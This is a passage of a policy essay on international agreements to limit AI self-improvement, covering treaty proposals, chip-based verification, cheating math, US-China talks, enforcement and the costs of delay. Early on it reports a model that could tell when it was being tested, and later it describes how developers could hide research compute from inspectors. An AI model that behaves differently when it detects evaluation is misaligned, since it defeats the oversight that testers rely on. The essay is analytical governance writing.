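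Access to a model also lets outsiders inform a release decision, but it doesn't give them the authority to stop it. Before OpenAI released Astra, outside testers found that the model could tell it was being tested around half the time. They told the company that they couldn't determine whether it was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway, according to 80,000 Hours (2026), a career advice organization. Critics would be less dependent on companies if the law guaranteed their access and their right to publish, because a company then couldn't withdraw either one after an unwelcome report.

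### More than one leader to persuade

Even successful influence may be wasted on a company that doesn't keep its lead. Epoch AI found that the top position in AI changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, with a median stay of about seven weeks. At that rate, the top position would typically change hands three or four times during a six-month campaign to win over the leader.

Influencing a company can still be worthwhile if it drops to second place, because it keeps its directors, staff and habits and may soon be first again. The value of that influence depends on how likely the company is to be in front when AI research becomes fully automated. Suppose that four companies each have a 25% chance. Completely persuading one of them gives a 25% chance of having persuaded the eventual leader. A measure that is only half as effective, but that all four adopt, does twice as much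 good on average.

The objection that a leader who slows down will be overtaken is probably right, but the turnover suggests that the leader may not lose much under present conditions. Anthropic's six-week delay is slightly shorter than the typical stay at the top, so the company risks losing about one turn in first place, and it could regain the lead with a later model.

Automated research would make a delay set a developer back much further. 80,000 Hours points out that a rival with fully automated research could make several months' worth of progress during a one-month pause. At ten times the present pace, a developer that delayed for six weeks would forgo more than a year of progress at today's rate. A leader is therefore easiest to persuade before the danger is greatest, and a promise to slow down later needs some way to make it binding, because the leader will be much more tempted to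 break it by then.

All this favors forms of influence that reach several developers at once. American law covers most of the leading ones. METR has worked with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and the signers of *Pacing the Frontier* came from at least four competing companies. A board seat or a job reaches only one company, so its value depends heavily on picking the right one. None of these routes gives much influence over a Chinese developer. Influencing one would require negotiation between the American and Chinese governments.

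## Could rivals agree to limit self-improvement, and check that the limits are kept?

A developer in a Stag Hunt wants to hold back as long as its rivals do. An agreement could assure it that they will, if the parties can define what they are limiting and check whether the others comply. Both are harder for self-improvement than for missiles. The limits are harder to define because AI research ranges from a model tidying up a researcher's code to one designing its own successor, and compliance is harder to check because most of this research runs on the same chips that serve customers.

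### What could they agree to?

The strictest option is a ban. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft treaty that comes close to one. MIRI is a nonprofit that has warned for years that superintelligence could kill everyone. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations, about a twentieth of the usual estimate for GPT-4, and monitor those above 10²². Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to keep the chips where inspectors could monitor them. People could keep using existing AI systems.

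The limit of 16 chips makes sense if a hidden group of chips that small can't do much harm. An H100 running at 40% of its top speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so 16 of them would need 18 days to reach 10²² operations and about five years to reach 10²⁴. But if algorithms keep improving threefold a year, work that takes five years today would take about 67 days three years from now. To keep the computing limit from gradually becoming ineffective, the draft also prohibits research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify, but research is much harder to police than chips.

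A red line prohibits one specific thing. In September 2025 more than 200 people, including ten Nobel laureates, asked governments to agree on international red lines for AI by the end of 2026, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*. The campaign's page, *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, now lists more than 300 prominent supporters and 90 organizations. For self-improvement, a red line might be that no AI system may start training its successor without a person's approval. That rule is easy to write, but a company could comply by having an employee approve whatever the AI recommends without checking it.

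Rivals could instead agree on safety conditions that a developer must meet before it goes further. The working group that Conitzer joined at the FAR.AI event tried to list such conditions. Its leader wanted them to be specific, concrete and achievable. One member couldn't imagine any reasonable list and declined to take part. The others were sceptical too, but they spent two sessions filling a spreadsheet with conditions, because they thought several would probably have to hold at once. They came up with many but never settled on a set.

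These were friendly people who mostly shared the same worries, whereas American and Chinese negotiators would start much further apart. The conditions in the spreadsheet also differ in how well anyone could check them. An inspector can test whether a laboratory's network keeps intruders out, but has no test for whether its researchers deeply understand how to align a superhuman system. Conitzer found the easier conditions unsatisfying and would first like people to have a coherent way of thinking about the question. So the conditions that rivals could verify may not be the ones that would make self-improvement safe.

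A limit on the rate of progress avoids some of this, because nobody has to decide when AI is safe enough, but it requires a way to measure progress. Developers could limit the computing power they use for research, the share of research that AI systems do, or the yearly rise in their models' test scores. Computing power is the easiest for inspectors to measure, but better algorithms would let developers progress faster without using more of it. Test scores are closer to what people worry about, but a developer could keep its best model away from the testers or train it to score badly. A workable agreement would probably limit computing power and use the other two as warning signs.

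### When should the slowdown start?

The main proposals differ on how much to do before the danger is certain. Under MIRI's draft, the parties would stop development now and resume only when it could proceed safely.

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training method behind ChatGPT and was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency until 2026, argues that developers should probably slow down at once, until they have the security, governance and risk management to stop when it matters most. He thinks that if they built AI as quickly and easily as they could, the chance of an AI takeover would be about 50%. The measures he proposes range from transparency and shared safety standards to international coordination. He made this case in the 2026 Hinton Lectures, which he and Wiblin have published. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking only for himself.

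Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare now to slow AI development, though not necessarily to slow it yet. Governments would set safety requirements for continued development, limit how fast capabilities grow, and be able to shut down high-stakes experiments. Automated research would take place in secure, isolated environments, for example on computers with no outside network connection. Governments would also develop verification tools in advance, negotiate agreements to pace progress "if needed", and tell one another how deterrence would apply during an intelligence explosion, to avoid accidental escalation.

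Amodei proposes three steps, which needn't happen strictly in order. Each frontier developer would first give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to its systems and processes. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, to the extent that they can verify compliance. Amodei doesn't want to halt training, but he thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers spent the time on alignment.

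Whether preparation is enough depends on how long it takes. Suppose that reliable verification would take 24 months to build and that fully automated research is 12 months away at the present pace. Developers would then have to halve their pace to have verification ready in time. If automation is three years away, they could prepare without slowing down. Nobody knows which case is closer, but early signs of a runaway process can look much like ordinary progress, so Christiano's order is safer. It also requires developers to give something up before there is proof that they need to, which few have been willing to do.

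### Could companies agree without their governments?

Four or five American companies could slow most frontier AI development by themselves, but competition law could make that illegal. It prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and rivals who agree to delay better products look much like a cartel. Saying that the delay is for safety may not help. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, whose code of ethics forbade members to compete on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court replied that the law does not allow the defense that competition itself is the problem.

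Companies can still adopt and publish their own limits, share information about accidents, lobby together for a law, or ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a particular plan. Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. Congress could provide that support by passing a temporary antitrust exemption, lasting a few years, for agreements on pace and safety standards but not on prices, customers or wages. A law that imposed the same limit on every developer would be simpler, because the companies wouldn't have to agree on anything.

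Besides competition law, competition with China limits any slowdown. Zilan Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes a passage in which Amodei says that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies are ahead, because otherwise Chinese projects that haven't slowed down will overtake them.

The arithmetic supports him if the follower keeps its speed. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and halves its pace. The follower gains half a month every month and catches up after a year. By then the leader has made six months of progress instead of twelve, a delay of six months. If the leader stops completely, the follower catches up after six months, and the delay is again six months. However much the leader slows down, it can't delay its progress by more than its lead before the follower catches up.

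However, a follower that copies the leader has less to copy when the leader slows down, so it slows down too. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is about six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if it couldn't follow the Americans closely. ChinaTalk concludes that restricting American companies' computing power or their use of automated research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. The United States might therefore be able to slow down somewhat without any agreement with China. These estimates are rough, and a Chinese government that saw a chance to take the lead might put more money and chips into AI than it does now.

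Qian doubts that American officials would ever feel far enough ahead to slow down. When she asked people in Washington how large a lead that would take, nobody had a clear answer. Chinese models kept testing months behind American ones, yet people still described China as catching up. "Get ahead first" can then serve as an objection to any limit, however large the lead. A government that meant to use its lead for safety could address this by stating in advance how large a lead would be enough.

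The Toda Peace Institute, replying to Amodei, objects to a coalition of democracies for a different reason. If the risks are as large as he describes, it argues, a group that leaves out half the world can't contain them. The institute wants a process in the UN General Assembly on verifying frontier AI, which arms-control experts would help design to work between countries that don't trust each other. It is right that the risks extend beyond the democracies, but a UN process could take years, and a single legislature can already regulate the American companies. It seems better to start with them and stay open to a wider agreement.

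### What inspectors could see

To check a limit on large training runs, inspectors would work from the chips outward:

1. They would count the chips. A handful of companies design and make nearly all advanced AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, supplies the most advanced machines for printing them. Inspectors could start from production records and follow each chip to its owner by serial number.
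2. They would find the data centers. A large one uses as much electricity as a city, so it shows up in grid records, and satellites can see the buildings, power lines and cooling equipment.
3. They would check what the registered chips are doing.
4. They would look for chips missing from the register, through intelligence work and tips from employees.

Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a method for the third step. Each chip would occasionally store a fingerprint of the model it was working on. Inspectors would collect the fingerprints from a random sample of chips, and the owner would have to produce training records that matched them. If a secret run used 1% of a company's chips, a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If it used 0.1%, the sample would have to be about 3,000 for the same chance. Inspectors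 can't sample chips they don't know about, so the method would miss a run that used only chips missing from the register.

These checks suit a big training run fairly well, because it ties up many thousands of closely connected chips for months. Automated research can instead consist of many separate copies of a model, each running on a few chips, along with a large number of small experiments. From outside, the copies look like a service answering customers. A company could spread them over several data centers, run them at night when demand is low, or stop them during an inspection. A rule that covered only final training runs would also have missed about nine-tenths of OpenAI's research computing in 2024.

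Evaluators embedded in a company can find information that monitoring its chips would miss. They can read the instructions that researchers give to AI agents, look through experiment logs, attend planning meetings and ask who approved the design of the next model. They could also count how many research tasks AI agents finish without human help and compare the total with what the company reports. Chan and colleagues want companies to report this kind of figure anyway, along with how they divide research spending and whether AI systems take part in high-stakes decisions, and evaluators could check that information too.

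Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Such supervision has benefits, but having supervisors on site at JPMorgan Chase in 2012 did not prevent its traders in London from losing more than $6 billion. Evaluators would also depend on the company to tell them where to look, and sometimes the company doesn't know. OpenAI, for example, took days to connect the attack on Hugging Face with its own testing.

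Inspections between states also risk giving away methods, since someone who can see how a laboratory automates its research can learn how to do it. The United States won't want a Chinese inspector reading Anthropic's experiment logs, and China won't want an American at DeepSeek. Arms control offers a partial answer. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors each lived beside one of the other side's missile plants for 13 years. They checked what left the plant but didn't study how it worked. For AI, inspectors from a neutral country might do the detailed checks and report only whether a developer had kept to the limit.

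Both governments would still have to trust an inspector that neither had chosen alone. Brakel wants countries to invest in hardware that could verify a future deal involving both China and the United States. If a chip could prove what kind of work it had done without revealing the details, the parties would have to trust fewer people. Such tools would also help check computing limits within one country. But even a perfect chip could show only that it had run a language model. To find out whether the model was helping a customer or designing its own successor, someone would have to read what it wrote.

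### How quickly would they have to catch a cheat?

Sceptics say that somebody will cheat. How much a cheat would gain depends on how fast it goes and how long it takes the others to respond. Suppose two developers start level and agree on a common pace. One secretly automates its research and goes s times as fast for t months. Measured at the agreed pace, it makes s × t months of progress while the other makes t, so its gain in months is

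(s − 1)t

A cheat that goes five times faster for two months gains eight months. If the parties can tolerate a gain of G months, they have to stop the cheat within G/(s − 1) months:

| Speed of the cheat | To hold the gain to 1 month | To hold it to 4 months | To hold it to 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1 month | 4 months | 8 months |
| 5 times | 8 days | 1 month | 2 months |
| 10 times | 3 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

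The time t runs until the cheating stops, which may be long after somebody first notices it. If inspectors need three weeks to find a violation and governments spend another five arguing about the evidence, t is already almost two months. Ordinary diplomacy might be fast enough at a twofold speed-up, but at tenfold the parties would need to have agreed beforehand on what counts as proof and what happens next.

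The stricter the agreement, the faster detection has to be. If an agreement halves everyone's pace, a developer that returns to its old speed moves twice as fast as the others, and one that reaches five times its old speed moves ten times as fast. A cheating developer may also keep accelerating. If it starts at twice the agreed pace and its speed doubles every month, its lead is worth about 7 months of progress at the agreed pace if it is caught after two months, and 39 if it is caught after four.

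An existing lead also affects how much each side has to fear from cheating. A developer that starts six months behind and cheats at five times the agreed pace needs a month and a half to catch up. So if ChinaTalk is right about the gap, the United States has some protection against Chinese cheating, while China has none against American cheating. An American developer that went five times faster for two months would extend a six-month lead to 14 months. Chinese negotiators therefore have reason to want tighter inspections than American negotiators do, though American officials usually talk as if the opposite were true.

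Once the honest side discovers the violation, it can drop the limit too. If it can reach the cheat's speed immediately, it covers those eight months of progress in 8/5, or 1.6, months. In general it stays behind by t(1 − 1/s) months, which is always less than the time the cheating lasted. The gap in capability would still be large, as in the earlier examples of unequal leads, and dropping the limit would bring back the danger that the agreement was meant to prevent. But a would-be cheat knows that its head start will be short. The honest side can respond this way only if it has kept the chips and staff it needs to restart, so an agreement that made everyone dismantle their laboratories would remove this protection.

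### What Washington and Beijing have agreed to

American and Chinese officials held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails at the time. On September 24, before meeting Xi Jinping in Washington, he wrote that the technology would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", according to The News International's *Trump says Superintelligence will be a ‘big topic’ with Xi* (2026).

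The two governments then agreed to continue the dialogue, with another exchange in November, and to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both announcements. They are nearly identical, except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name, and the Chinese one calls it AI. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, but it didn't adopt it.

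Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA for *US, China plan AI incident channel* that to set up the channel, each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and probably hire technical staff to run the channel. He thinks a likely trigger would be an AI agent that breaks into computers in the other country. The channel could keep a government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it would do little about self-improvement, because a laboratory's research can speed up smoothly without any incident to report.

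On November 10 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that in the next round of talks he expected both sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). He had earlier mentioned protocols for uncontrollable AI agents as a possible subject, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*.

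Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to always involve humans in military decisions that use AI, and not to let AI carry out major military actions by itself (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The agreement doesn't appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it, and according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, they still have to decide what counts as a major action. Trump said the next day that the two countries would do "some joint guardrails". China's record of the meeting is short, according to jacquesthibs's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), but the state news agency quoted Xi as saying that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under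 human control" (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

By early December, neither side had publicly accepted any limit on the pace of AI development or on how much AI research AI systems may do. The Shenzhen agreement concerns how armies use AI, not how companies build it. In the same week, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese organizations rent in other countries. Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead.

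China has given mixed signals too. Four days before Trump's remark about guardrails, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published a warning that AI could develop goals of its own in an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Beijing's officials may be starting to share Amodei's worry, but the article didn't call for slowing down, and some readers took it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. Meanwhile, jacquesthibs reports that the Chinese developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

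Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest September outcome may be close to the most the relationship allows for now. Trump and Xi should have another chance in Miami, where the G20 leaders meet on December 14 and 15. AsiaOne expects them to discuss tariff cuts and the trade truce there. The American hosts are trying to narrow the summit's agenda, according to myportal.gr's *Δεν προσκαλούν τους επικεφαλής του ΔΝΤ και της Παγκόσμιας Τράπεζας στη G20*, so a broad agreement on AI is unlikely there.

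### What the other countries want

On September 21 the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The 22 signatories include the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, South Africa and Kenya, and the president of the European Commission. They ask companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They ask governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, "enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

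The United States, China, Britain and France didn't sign the statement. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the statement isn't binding and doesn't name the thresholds. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* observes that the statement doesn't ask outright for a slowdown either. Testing before release would also come too late to control self-improvement inside a company.

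The statement could still matter because its signatories include the Netherlands, home to ASML, and Germany, which supplies the mirrors and lenses for ASML's chipmaking machines. These countries can't limit what OpenAI does in California, but they could help keep the register of chips that a verification system would need, or make future sales of equipment depend on it. The proposed institution could also start developing verification methods before the two main powers agree on anything. If those powers changed their minds after a serious accident, they would then have working methods to adopt.

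### Who would enforce it?

An agreement needs a way to respond to a country that breaks it. MIRI's draft goes furthest, and would permit parties to disable AI hardware in a country that was building superintelligence, by military action if necessary. This might work against a small country, but against China or the United States it has the same weakness as deterrence by sabotage, because few governments would bomb a nuclear power over a data center. If the parties wouldn't carry out the threat, making it adds risk and does little to restrain anyone.

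If the two main powers kept an agreement, it would probably be because each preferred it to a race. Each could then punish cheating by resuming the race, which is a believable threat in a Stag Hunt. Short of war, the parties could also stop selling chips and chip-making equipment to the violator, stop repairing what it already has, and publish the evidence. These penalties work slowly, so they would help more against a cheat that was twice as fast than against one that was ten times as fast.

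Whoever enforced the limits might also become too powerful. A body that knew the location of every advanced chip and could switch any of them off would be tempting to capture, because a government that controlled it could hold everyone else back while its own laboratory went ahead. The usual way to reduce this danger is to separate inspection from punishment. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites and reports what it finds, and its board can refer a case to the UN Security Council, but the agency has no army and can't impose sanctions. An AI agency could work the same way, with no laboratory of its own and with inspectors from rival countries checking each other's reports. The Toda Peace Institute would go further and let an international body restrict the most dangerous systems directly. That would make enforcement quicker, but it would also matter much more who ran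 the body.

A pacing agreement could entrench the companies as well. Developers who already have frontier models might welcome rules that keep newcomers out. Brakel also warns that new oversight must not include a "liability shield" protecting them from lawsuits. Limits on speed don't require barriers to newcomers or a liability shield, and governments can refuse to offer either in exchange for the companies' cooperation.

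### What would delay cost?

Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If Amodei is right, some people will die because slowing down delayed a cure, and people who favor a pause should acknowledge this.

By a rough calculation, an agreement that delayed advanced AI by a year would save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance that AI kills everyone by more than about 0.4 percentage points. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent half of those deaths, 30 million people would die because of the delay, or about 0.4% of the 8.2 billion people alive. The calculation leaves out people not yet born. Its assumptions also favor the case against delay, because many cures would have to wait for clinical trials anyway, and most proposals would let people keep using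 existing AI for medicine.

For someone who shares Christiano's view of the danger, 0.4 points is a very low threshold. Someone who puts the total risk at one in a thousand would never accept the trade, because removing all of that risk would be a reduction of only 0.1 points. For everyone in between, the answer depends on whether the extra year would really be used for safety. If companies just waited for a set date and then carried on as before, the delay would lead to the same 30 million deaths and save very few lives.

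### The jump when limits end

Chip factories could keep running during a pause in training. Suppose the world's stock of AI chips doubles every year and a ban on large training runs lasts three years. Developers would then have eight times as many chips when the ban ends. If chips had been doubling and algorithms tripling in efficiency each year before the ban, for a combined sixfold gain, an eightfold jump would equal about 14 months of progress at the old rate, and it could all arrive in the first training run. The ban would still have delayed progress by well over a year and a half, but the next step would be larger than any before it, with less chance to learn from the models in between.

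The same stock of chips makes cheating more tempting while the limits are in force. A government with millions of chips running ordinary services could switch them to training or research within days, long before anyone else could build a data center to match.

Negotiators could reduce the problem by limiting chip production too, though that would hurt everyone who wants the chips for ordinary services. They could also end a ban in stages. In the example, a cap that at most doubled each year would spread the jump over three years. Limiting the rate of progress from the start would have a similar effect, because developers would use new chips as they arrived and build up a smaller reserve. In this respect, a rate limit is easier to end than a complete halt, and governments that can't say when they would lift a ban may find a rate limit easier to accept. They would still have to be able to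 catch a developer that broke the limit, and for automated research nobody can yet do that reliably from outside the company.

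## How should the choice depend on who is choosing and what they believe?

A government that seeks an agreement might not get one, or might get one it can't verify. If it had slowed down during the negotiations, it would then have to race from a worse position. Racing is also a gamble, since it could end in a rival's victory or a catastrophe. The better gamble depends on the odds, how bad it would be to lose, and who is choosing.

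### A worked comparison

To illustrate with hypothetical numbers, suppose that a safe win for our side is worth 1, a safe win for a rival is worth v, and a catastrophe is worth 0. Someone who thinks the rival would use its power about as well as we would might set v at 0.9, while someone who thinks the rival's victory would be nearly as bad as extinction might set it at 0.1.

- Racing has a 30% chance of catastrophe. If that doesn't happen, our side wins 70% of the time.
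- A successful agreement has a 10% chance of catastrophe. Otherwise the two sides share the benefits equally, which is worth (1 + v)/2.
- A failed attempt at agreement leads to a race with the same 30% risk, but our side has lost time and wins only 50% of the time.

With v at 0.5, racing is worth 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5), or 0.595. By the same method, a successful agreement is worth 0.675 and a failed attempt 0.525. Compared with racing, seeking an agreement gains 0.08 if it works and loses 0.07 if it doesn't, so it is the better choice if its chance of success is above about 47%.

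| Assumptions | Racing | Successful agreement | Failed attempt | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v = 0.5, racing risk 30% | 0.595 | 0.675 | 0.525 | 47% |
| v = 0.8, racing risk 30% | 0.658 | 0.810 | 0.630 | 16% |
| v = 0, racing risk 30% | 0.490 | 0.450 | 0.350 | agreement never wins |
| v = 0.5, racing risk 25% | 0.638 | 0.675 | 0.563 | 67% |
| v = 0.5, racing risk 10% | 0.765 | 0.675 | 0.675 | agreement never wins |

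The choice depends just as much on how people feel about the rival as on whether an agreement is possible, which is what they usually argue about. If v is below 1/6, our side should race even if an agreement were certain. If v is 0.8, a one-in-six chance of success is enough to justify seeking an agreement.

An agreement is also better only if racing is much more dangerous. If the two are equally safe, our side gives up its better odds of winning by agreeing and gets nothing in return. With v at 0.5, even a guaranteed agreement is better only if the risk from racing is above about 21%.

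Influence can lower the risk from racing, such as by getting the leading developer to test its systems more carefully. Cutting that risk from 30% to 25% adds about 0.04 to the value of racing. Seeking an agreement then needs a 67% chance of success, up from 47%, to be better than racing. If the real chance is 60%, our side should seek an agreement before the improvement but race after it, because both plans have become better but racing has improved more. If the same safety work also halved the risk under an agreement to 5%, the required chance would be only 50%, and seeking an agreement would still be the better choice.

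Much also depends on how far our side would fall behind by trying to negotiate. If it wouldn't fall behind at all, a failed attempt would be exactly as good as racing, and in the first row of the table, any chance of an agreement would be worth pursuing. That is a good reason to start talks before slowing down, though a rival may not take an offer seriously from a side still developing AI at full speed.

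Averages like these allow a large enough prize to outweigh a catastrophe. Cibralic (2026), in *The Strategist's Dilemma*, rejects this. National leaders have special duties to their own citizens but also a duty to prevent grave harm to anyone. Cibralic argues that catastrophic and irreversible risk should limit which strategies are permissible, and that leaders should weigh their own country's interests only when choosing among those.

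Suppose a government would accept at most a 20% risk of catastrophe. It would have to rule out racing in every row of the table except the last, even when v is 0 and racing has the best average. But a failed negotiation leads to the same race, so the government would also need a fallback other than racing, such as slowing down alone and spending heavily on defense. A country that fears its rival would find that hard to accept. Still, it is hard to see how a leader could justify a 30% risk of catastrophe to people in other countries who never agreed to it.

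### How others sort the strategies

In December 2024, Martin, Bullock and Katzke ranked strategies by how difficult alignment is and how soon advanced AI arrives. The worked example shows why difficulty matters. If alignment is so hard that racing carries a 90% risk and an agreement 30%, an agreement needs only about a 2% chance of success to be worth pursuing. If alignment is easy, the two risks are close and there is little reason to seek an agreement.

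If alignment is so hard that both options carry a 90% risk, racing oddly comes out ahead again, by 0.085 to 0.075. Both options are terrible in that case, and the only agreement worth having would be one not to build the technology. Timing mainly affects the chance of success, because negotiators and engineers need years to work out terms and build ways to verify them.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has sorted plans A to D by the level of political will they require. This is sensible because a safety team whose own chief executive won't listen can't use a plan that needs a treaty, and a plan designed for that team would waste the opportunity if governments were ready to act.

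Greenblatt is also a co-author of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario that works out a very ambitious plan, also called Plan A. In it, humanity delays superintelligence until 2040, publishes all AI research and lets dozens of companies around the world catch up with the frontier. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan's core as an arms control deal, in which the United States and China regulate frontier development together so that neither has to worry about the other cutting corners. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarizing an interview with co-author Daniel Kokotajlo, present *AI 2040* as a proposal rather than a prediction.

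The public may support such a plan more than politicians assume. Roussel and colleagues cite polling in which 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. But respondents gave nothing up by answering, and they might feel differently if a slowdown hurt their pensions. Semafor reports that supporters of faster development have criticized the plan because they reject the idea that superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity. But people can want an agreement without believing that, and in the worked example a 30% risk is enough reason to want one.

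Another way to compare plans is to count the conditions each one needs to succeed. *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* lists eight conditions in a simplified version of Google's April 2025 safety plan and notes that the plan fails if any one of them fails. If the conditions were independent and each were 95% likely to hold, the chance that all eight hold would be about 66%. With two independent routes to safety, each 50% likely to work, the chance that at least one works would be 75%.

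The post recommends a report by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, who compare four scenarios and prefer "Off Switch and Halt", in which people build the means to stop AI development and then stop it. According to *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans*, this strategy depends on the fewest conditions. That is an advantage, but a plan with few conditions can still be unlikely to succeed. If governments have a 30% chance of agreeing to a halt, the plan is less likely to work than one that depends on eight conditions, each 95% likely.

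### The case for keeping options open

The research institute RAND has published the most detailed argument for not choosing yet. RAND's *Maintaining Freedom of Action* (2026) argues that every major strategy rests on assumptions nobody has settled, and that committing too early or too late would close off other options. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, describes its seven model strategies:

- Under Dominance, the United States leads and suppresses everyone else.
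- Under Co-Development, it builds safe superintelligence in a consortium that includes China.
- Under Preparedness, it relies on voluntary commitments, outside evaluation and the ability to recover from accidents.
- Under Moratorium, all countries accept a verifiable halt above certain thresholds.
- Under Deterrence, it halts its own frontier development and prevents foreign programs from continuing, destroying them if necessary.
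- Under Continuity of Society, it builds scattered, self-sustaining settlements in case everything else fails.
- Under Acceleration, it trusts markets and rapid iteration to produce safety along the way.

Five uncertainties determine which of them makes sense:

| Uncertainty | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Is AI close to being too dangerous? | Buy time and build defenses | The case for faster development is stronger |
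| Can people and advanced AI coexist stably? | Building and deploying it looks better | Restrain or suppress development |
| Can countries cooperate on restraint? | Cooperative strategies become possible | Restraint requires coercion |
| Can one country gain and keep a decisive advantage? | Acting alone may be sensible | Nobody can dictate terms to the world |
| Can a government suppress dangerous AI programs? | Deterrence becomes possible | Others can carry on while it holds back |

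RAND recommends spending money now on measures that keep several of these strategies available, such as AI safety research, tools to monitor computing power and verify agreements, modernized security agencies, and "break-glass" plans for a crisis. Other RAND researchers recommend similar hedges. *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) compares six model strategies and identifies "no-regret steps" that could be the foundation for a fuller strategy. Sarma and colleagues looked for policies on self-improvement that perform well however it develops.

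This approach suits the evidence, because most of the five questions are unresolved. But a country that keeps its options open while its companies go as fast as they can is in practice following Acceleration. Clark thinks this mostly describes current American strategy, and compares it to spending a car's whole budget on the engine and nothing on brakes or seatbelts. He co-founded an AI company, but he seems right about where the money is going.

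Waiting is valuable only if it leads to better information. If our side thinks racing is equally likely to carry a 10% or a 50% risk, then with v at 0.5 and a 60% chance of an agreement, seeking an agreement now is worth 0.615. If our side could first learn the true risk, it would race if the risk were 10% and seek an agreement if it were 50%. Waiting would then be better unless the chance of an agreement fell below about 30% in the meantime.

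But if a government waited and learned nothing, it would have a worse chance of an agreement. If the chance started at 60% and fell by five points a month, it would be below the 47% threshold after three months. Since early measurements may not show whether self-improvement will run away, a government that waits should decide beforehand what evidence would change its mind and when it will act without that evidence.

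### Can one actor combine the responses?

A leading state can use its lead as bargaining power. In the worked example, an equal split is generous to a weaker rival that would win only 30% of races. If a failed attempt at agreement would reduce this rival's chance of winning to 10%, and v is 0.5, the rival should seek an agreement when the chance of success is above about 24%. The leader needs 47%, so it will refuse to try if the chance is 40%.

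Now suppose the agreement divides the benefits 70 to 30, in line with the odds of winning. The leader's threshold drops to 29% and the rival's rises to 35%, so both should try for an agreement. An equal split can therefore prevent an agreement that an unequal one would allow. However, the rival's leaders might not be able to accept the smaller share in public.

The same lead can also frighten a rival out of negotiating. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) warn that adversaries may become more likely to take extreme preventive action if they see American AI as a severe enough threat. They suggest that the United States could demonstrate that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. In the worked example, a rival that believed this might raise its v from 0.5 to 0.8, which would lower its threshold for seeking an equal agreement from 24% to 12%. *Promoting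 Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* likewise proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats to sabotage a rival's projects.

A government won't reassure anyone much with restraint it can abandon overnight, but giving up the lead is a large sacrifice. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which contains MIRI's draft treaty, acknowledges that the agreement would mean giving up the American technological lead and that verification could leak sensitive information. MIRI's researchers think racing is even more dangerous. A negotiator who agreed with them would still want to secure something in return before giving up the lead.

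AI Futures Project tries to limit the damage if a deal fails. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, which covers the same interview with Kokotajlo, if the deal collapsed, each side could destroy the computing power the other had added since it was made. They could use kill switches, or the two countries could build their new data centers on neutral ground, for example American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where a rival could destroy them without bloodshed or a world war.

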